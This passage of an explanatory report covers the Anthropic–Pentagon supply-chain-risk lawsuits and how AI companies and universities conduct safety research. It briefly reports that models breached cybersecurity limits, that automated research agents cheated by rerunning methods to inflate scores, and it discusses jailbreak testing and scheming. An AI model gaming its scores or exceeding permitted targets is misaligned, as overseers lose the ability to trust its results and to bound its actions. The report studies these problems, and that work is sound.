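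The next day, President Donald Trump directed every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as office correspondence.

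In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and State Departments, had already begun to cut off access to them. Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

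### The two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with the orders by Trump and Hegseth, in the federal district court in San Francisco. Challenges under the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, must go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 blocking the measures before her while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request.

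On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict. MeriTalk reported at the time that the combined effect was to exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, while it could still work with other agencies and defense contractors could still use Claude in their other business.

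Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements. A plaintiff making such a claim has to show that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The Northern District of California found evidence of the motive in the government's own statements. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. But it also claimed that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract said, which implied that accepting the terms would not have removed the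 risk. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. According to Mondaq, she found that the risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled". Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

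On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. He relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and on instances where Claude had refused requests from government users. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

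Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. He thought the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The evidence about this incident is thin. An Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and Judge Lin found nothing in the government's file to show whether the concern was technical, legal or moral. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The uncertainty could still matter to a commander, because a supplier that raises doubts about one operation might object to the next.

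### Why the courts reached different results

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
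| What the law covers | National security systems | Certain information technology products |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |

Lin concluded that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary subverting a system. The D.C. Circuit did not need to find that Anthropic was an adversary. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design when it trains restrictions into the model. The majority rejected the argument that "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the whole definition to people with bad motives. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble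 intentions" and said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the San Francisco case.

The courts also focused on different stages of Claude's development and use. Judge Lin emphasized that Anthropic can't access a model after delivery. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had found that each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Those tests reduce the risk of an unwelcome surprise, but they may not catch a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation.

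The courts disagreed over free speech, and the wording of the laws doesn't explain why. Both considered the same dispute in the same weeks. Lin found that the government acted because Anthropic had criticized it in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Lin was also reviewing the social media posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology, which are some of the strongest evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under § 4713. But Hegseth signed both designations in the same week, so his motive is unlikely to have differed much between them.

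They also disagreed about notice. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice if it finds an urgent national security interest, and Katsas was satisfied that the Pentagon had informed Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterward. In its petition for a rehearing, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority excused procedural errors on the ground that an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

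### The case for each side

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as being over who decides what an AI system can safely do. Anthropic said Claude was not ready for two uses, and the Pentagon said the decision belonged to it, not to a private company.

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can limit what the military does, but neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's executives. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" still leaves the military bound by the laws on war and surveillance. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an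 operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander can't stop in the middle of an attack to ask a company what its contract means. Michael said Anthropic had once proposed a similar arrangement, in which the Pentagon would call for permission if it needed an exception.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a job it believes the product can't do. The company trains Claude and studies how it fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons contains information the buyer may lack. The government can still act by buying another model, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. On this view, Anthropic refused to take part in some military operations but never claimed a veto over them.

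The surveillance ban is harder to defend as a technical judgment. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but much of its objection was that the law allows too much surveillance. That is a political opinion, and the Pentagon could reply that Anthropic should take it to Congress. Anthropic could answer that until Congress acts, a private company has no obligation to help.

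A supplier's refusal carries more weight when the buyer has few alternatives. The military loses some time and money if several developers offer models of similar quality, but if one developer is far ahead, its terms start to work like a veto. In June 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. But the government also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a model especially good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. This suggests that Anthropic was hard to replace in at least one field.

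Hegseth's January order also applies the "any lawful use" clause to other developers' contracts. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the contract, so his description is weak evidence about what OpenAI agreed to.

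Neither side's argument about military decisions justifies everything the government did. Even if the Pentagon must control how it uses AI, that doesn't mean a contractor should drop Claude in work unrelated to the military. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but objected to the wider punishment.

### What the rulings leave open

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, contractors should treat this as a current legal requirement despite Anthropic's win in San Francisco. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

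On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The objection is serious because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. In the San Francisco case, the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Section 4713 does limit agencies by requiring the agency head to determine in writing that the action is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. How much these limits protect a supplier depends on how closely courts examine such findings.

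Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats the law was meant to address. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote.

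The two sides still describe the disputed terms differently. Michael said in a November 20 interview, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Both categories are much broader than the two bans in the court records, since a company could help design a missile without letting an AI system decide when to fire it.

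No court has ruled on whether the government could force a developer to supply a model without restrictions, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress could settle that question by amending the act. It could also specify in § 4713 whether a domestic supplier's openly stated contract terms count as a supply chain risk.

The laws in these cases govern purchasing. They don't determine whether the military may let an AI system choose and attack targets on its own, or analyze data about Americans in bulk. If Congress prohibited either practice, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it regardless of the supplier's usage policy.

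## Safety research inside AI companies

Anthropic drew on its knowledge of how Claude fails when it warned the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. AI developers learn much of what they know about their models' failures from their own safety research. Their staff can study a model before outsiders have access to it, and the developers decide which projects to fund, how to act on the findings and what to publish.

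### From a research idea to a release decision

The dangers a company has committed to tracking determine part of its research agenda. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its safety policy, made one team responsible for researching, testing for and forecasting serious risks. That team also collected proposals from other groups, such as security and policy research, for reducing those risks.

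Other projects build on earlier ones. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that fixes safety failures in language models with little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described agents that tested their own ideas for supervising a strong model with a weaker one. A larger study followed in August. *A3* and the August study came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so fellows as well as permanent staff work on these questions.

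It is harder to see how companies divide staff and computing power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides whether to release a model, but it doesn't reserve a share of staff or computing power for safety research. A published study may report what its experiments cost, but not which other proposals the company turned down.

At OpenAI, safety findings inform release decisions through two written reports, one on what a model can do and one on how well its safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI promises to reduce the risks sufficiently before deploying any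 model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. For models that reach the "Critical" threshold, it must also reduce the risks sufficiently during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the board committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

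This process can only address problems that show up in testing. After incidents in which its models breached cybersecurity limits, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed such severe misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers intend. The company then added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved without going beyond the permitted targets.

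Companies decide separately whether to publish their safety research. OpenAI says it will publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier model release, but that promise covers tests of the model, not everything its safety teams learn. Anthropic posts much of its work on its own *Alignment Science Blog*, where it doesn't need a journal's approval. In a post there for the company, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) said that developers do a significant part of the research on alignment evaluations internally, and either don't publish it or publish it after long delays.

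Even published work may not have had outside review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research by companies, nonprofits and the UK's AI Security Institute on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. None of it had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one.

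### What companies study and what they neglect

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the published work of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington). Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, the study counted 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

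The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open database of publications, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", and added research from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. They then used an OpenAI model to decide from each paper's title and abstract whether it concerned safety and which of eight categories it belonged to. The model was o3-mini according to the main text, but GPT-4o mini according to a note on one of the charts.

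Most of the analysis divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI of all kinds and the companies had 1,527. Other researchers cited the company papers about 120,000 times and the university papers about 79,000 times.

Companies' most cited safety research was on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Universities were far more prominent in research on ethics and bias, such as unjustified differences in how a model treats people of different races or genders. Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for papers on risks that appear once people use a system. The table shows the results, adjusted for authorship.

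| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behavior, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, including advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

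The universities published about six times as many papers as the companies on medicine and misinformation, compared with 2.3 times as many overall. The companies published nearly as many papers as the universities only on accuracy and copyright, and there were hardly any copyright papers. No paper on behavior covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four papers in the database covered moderation and filtering.

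Universities also did little work on the topics in the table, which made up 6% of their generative AI papers, compared with 4% for companies. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and a concern with human extinction. That explanation is plausible, but a count of papers can't show why a company chose a topic.

### How far paper counts can be trusted

The total of 9,439 is uncertain. The study lists 8,261 papers under "all generative AI" and reaches 9,439 by adding the 1,178 safety papers. Either the label is wrong and safety papers make up 12% of the total, or the study counted them twice and their share is 14%.

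The citation totals are also sensitive to missing papers. OpenAI's best-known alignment paper, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. The keyword search could miss a paper that described misinformation in other words. The study says that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias, but its charts omit numbers for small categories, so the companies may have published a few such papers.

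Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access*, but it uses the same sample, which ends in March 2025.

The more recent *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, though one of the 2026 conferences had not yet taken place. A language model classified 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers, and their yearly share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The largest topic, with 657 papers, was interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. By this measure, the three companies contribute to only a small part of the field, but the count leaves out blog posts and preprints, which make up a large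 part of safety research.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The figures are not limited to company research, which suggests that companies are not alone in neglecting such harms. However, the gap is partly due to the definitions, because each paper could belong to only one class and research on discrimination counted as ethics.

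*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examined only the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A blog post and a paper may represent very different amounts of work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that counting papers also doesn't measure their quality and can miss useful results in other forms, such as software. None of these counts includes unpublished company research.

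### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models, which an outside researcher could not have done without permission. The companies published their results on August 27.

Bowman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In the largest test, an agent built on Claude held thousands of long conversations with the models in invented situations, and Claude then scored their behavior. Overall, o3 and o4-mini did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

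OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which helped them avoid false statements but made them less useful.

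Neither company claimed the comparison was exact. Anthropic had built its main test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of the conversations. In one of its tests, OpenAI took prompts from people who had looked for weaknesses in particular models and replayed them on the others, which can miss a weakness that only Claude has.

Outsiders could repeat parts of the work, since they could query the same models and Anthropic was releasing some of its test materials. But they could not test the models with the relaxed filters or find out which internal tests the companies had left out. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This helps catch errors but gives each company a chance to object to unwelcome findings, and readers can't tell whether either company objected.

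The exercise required the companies' cooperation more than their computing power. It covered only models that were already public, so it did not show how either company supervised its internal systems. Anthropic expected such joint work to remain a small part of its testing because it takes so much coordination. It thought openly releasing test materials would be easier to repeat on a large scale.

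### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) examines whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in other models, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

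The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a perfect score of 1, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each test. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test, so an agent can't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest.

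For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved on the original model in a test the agents had not seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%.

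The contest was uneven because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the humans could not. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores usually owes something to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that agents can try many methods cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

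The check for side effects was loose, generally rejecting a method only if it lowered a model's instruction-following score by more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

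The study's final experiment required an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, which only Anthropic had. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. The early version then scored 65% on a simulated test of its behavior, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Outsiders can check much of the main experiment because it used open-weight models and mostly public tests, but they would need the early version of Claude to repeat the final experiment. Claude models also proposed the methods, watched for cheating and served as both questioner and judge in the behavioral tests. An outside group could rescore the small models with a different judge, but only Anthropic could arrange the same check for the early Claude.

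### The case for company-led research

Companies have access to versions of a model that nobody else can study. The final Claude experiment shows why this matters, because it tested a training method while Anthropic could still use it. But companies have this advantage because they control access, and a developer could let outsiders work on the same version, as some have begun to do with embedded evaluators. Access is therefore a good reason to do research inside companies, but a weaker reason for companies to direct it.

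Companies also have far more computing power than most universities, and some failures appear only in large models or in tasks that run for days. But some useful research needs less. The 1,601 training runs in the study of automated researchers, at half an hour each, add up to about 800 hours on one processor.

Safety teams at a developer can also put their findings into practice directly. Anthropic's new hacking test is a documented example. OpenAI says GPT-5 improved on sycophancy and misuse, two problems Anthropic had found in OpenAI's older models. The joint exercise may not have caused the improvement, because OpenAI was already working on both problems. Outsiders can also change products, as the Gender Shades researchers say they did, but they have to rely on publicity or persuasion. A company's own team can add a test to the release process.

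### The case against company-led research

Critics argue that companies choose research topics that suit their business. Strauss and colleagues document that companies published little on several harms to users, but the commercial motive is their inference. Silva argues that company safety policies also determine which tests researchers build, and notes that most of these policies contain no threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. In the companies' defense, universities also published little on these harms to users, and safety made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%). Companies may also study such harms without publishing the results.

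Critics complain that AI companies publish their research selectively. Researchers at Anthropic confirm that companies withhold or delay some work. Strauss and colleagues report that companies typically require university partners to get approval before publishing. They also found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite press reports that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons.

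None of this proves that a company has hidden a damaging safety result. Some secrecy is justified; Anthropic, for example, removed details about weapons from the conversations it published. Both companies also reported unflattering results about their own models in the 2025 exercise. But outsiders don't know how many such results exist, so they can't tell from a few published examples how much remains hidden.

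A company can also overrule its safety researchers. OpenAI's framework lets its leadership reject the advisory group's recommendations, but the framework doesn't show how often this happens or whether commercial pressure is the reason. OpenAI could reply that somebody has to make the final decision, that experts can be too cautious, and that the board oversees the outcome. Even a public list of rejected recommendations might not show how much influence the safety team has, because it would leave out any recommendations the team withheld under internal pressure.

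## Safety research in universities

University researchers can study questions that no company wants to pay for, and can publish unwelcome findings without review by a company's lawyers. But most have little computing power and no access to the internals of the most capable models. Many of the people they train go to work for the companies that build those models.

### What universities add

Freedom to choose topics is the advantage academics mention most. In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee says that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, mainly for passages that might embarrass the company. He says researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. This is only one account, but it describes a pressure that professors don't face. However, Allen and Taufer (2026) point out in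 *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that promotion often depends on winning grants, so faculty may study what is fundable instead of what they consider most important.

Peer review adds a check by specialists who had no part in the work. They can ask for a missing comparison, question an interpretation or recommend rejection. Reviewers sometimes miss errors, but they don't work for the author's employer and have no commercial interest in its findings.

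Universities also bring in other disciplines. One concern in AI safety is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A paper described in Transformer compares research on scheming with the ape language studies of about 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the apes' behavior. The paper treats scheming as a serious concern and calls for stricter experiments for that reason. Economics, law and medicine can supply similar lessons, along with knowledge of the settings where people use AI.

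Universities also train researchers, many of whom later work at companies and nonprofits. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety has become a very popular topic and that academia has no shortage of students. Supervisors are harder to find. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post by a PhD student, counts experienced supervisors among academia's main strengths, but a commenter replied that most advisers of safety students had little useful to say about the long-term problem.

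### Computing power, model access and staff

AI researchers train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs). According to a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Transformer estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from a university.

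A shortage of GPUs limits which claims academics can check. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that groups without industrial-scale computing can study smaller models and efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies report about frontier systems.

The effect is harder to find in publication records. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to attract more citations, but there was no strong correlation between computing power and whether the authors worked in universities or industry. Published papers are a biased sample for this purpose because they leave out projects that researchers abandoned or never started for lack of GPUs.

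The second constraint is access to the models. When a prompt is refused, a researcher who can only send prompts may be unable to tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the prompt, or the user interface cut off the answer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that rigorous work often needs the scores a model assigns to possible next words, the version from before safety training, and a fixed copy that doesn't change during a study. They compared seven developers in March 2024 and found that only OpenAI and Meta gave outsiders anything beyond a model's final output. Four of the seven ran programs that gave selected researchers access. Those figures are more than two years old, and newer models have since replaced the ones they describe.

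Moving to a company doesn't always solve the access problem. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, but Transformer also reported that some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

The third constraint is the loss of staff. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an earlier study's finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. The rate among safety researchers could be higher or lower. Pay is one obvious reason. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. When a new PhD leaves, the university loses a possible future supervisor as well as a researcher.

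### Public computing programs

The main US attempt to narrow the gap in computing power is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models from federal agencies and private partners. GovExec (2026) lists NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among those partners and reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF is instead turning it into a lasting program.

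On September 1, 2026, NSF announced an operations center for NAIRR. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is $35 million over five years and that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a single national portal, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply the computing.

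The award averages $7 million a year. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals, the money covers operations and coordination but not research or infrastructure, so none of it can be used to buy GPUs. The computing power has to come from existing federal systems and from partners, some of which sell the models that safety researchers want to test.

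NSF also plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs. Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) reports that each award will be $4 million to $12 million over five years and that proposals are due on November 4. Here too, the federal money pays for coordination and training, and the regional partners have to find the computing power. An older NSF program called ACCESS, which allocates time on research computers, has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current award ends in 2027.

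Public computing programs don't automatically reach the researchers with the fewest resources. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of users of the national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Safety researchers also have to compete with researchers in other fields, since NAIRR's goals include faster discovery in areas from biomedicine to fusion energy as well as AI interpretability, security and trust.

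No law establishes NAIRR, so it depends on NSF's priorities and budget. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would do so, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

### What open-weight models can and cannot answer

Open-weight models suit questions about how language models work in general and how training changes them. A researcher can inspect the internal numbers, retrain the model, keep a copy for years and run forbidden prompts without losing an account. For example, the main experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers retrained small open-weight models. A university group with four comparable GPUs could repeat the training runs in a little over eight days, not counting the agents and the tests.

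Researchers need closed models to study particular products that are built on them. In the winter of 2023–2024, the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus published evidence that the image generator Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". They could not have shown this with an open-weight model, because the result depended on Midjourney's own training data and filters. Studying how a new capability appears, or how a frontier model behaves before its safety training, requires more access than customers have. The last experiment in the Anthropic study used an early version of Claude that no outsider had.

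Findings from small open models may carry over to larger closed ones, but someone has to test whether they do. According to Longpre and colleagues, most outside testing in early 2024 focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download, and OpenAI's models, which many people used.

### How a safety test becomes a breach of contract

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hosted chatbot will write hate speech if the request is in an uncommon language. She opens an ordinary account and sends several hundred such requests. The developer's usage policy forbids them whatever their purpose, and breaching that policy also breaches the terms of service. The developer's software flags her account and the developer closes it, so she loses access to the model for this project and for all her other work on it. She may also hesitate to publish what she has already found, because the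 paper would document her breach.

Longpre and colleagues explain that a US developer could also try to sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to a computer without authorization, or under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. How these laws apply to a cleverly worded prompt is uncertain, and a researcher without a legal department may not want to be the test case.

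Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney suspended accounts most often, including Southen's, which it suspended repeatedly and without warning. He lost the subscription fee each time, and bans on his credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open a new account. Longpre and colleagues withheld details of most other cases to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check them. They also wrote that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely.

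Fear of suspension can harm research even when no one is suspended. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who picked milder attacks, studied text because images seemed riskier, or shared results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred altogether and can't show how common the problem was.

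### The 2024 letter and the safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, more than 200 researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testing. ReadWrite named the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and the journalist Julia Angwin among the signatories. By June, more than 350 people had signed, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024).

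The letter accompanied the proposal by Longpre and colleagues for two safe harbors, meaning promises not to punish conduct that meets set conditions. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Researchers would have to report a flaw promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and stay away from other people's data. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, although Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time gave them that role.

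Under the technical safe harbor, which addresses the closing of researchers' accounts, a developer would either let a trusted outside body, such as a university or the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an explanation and a fair appeal. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

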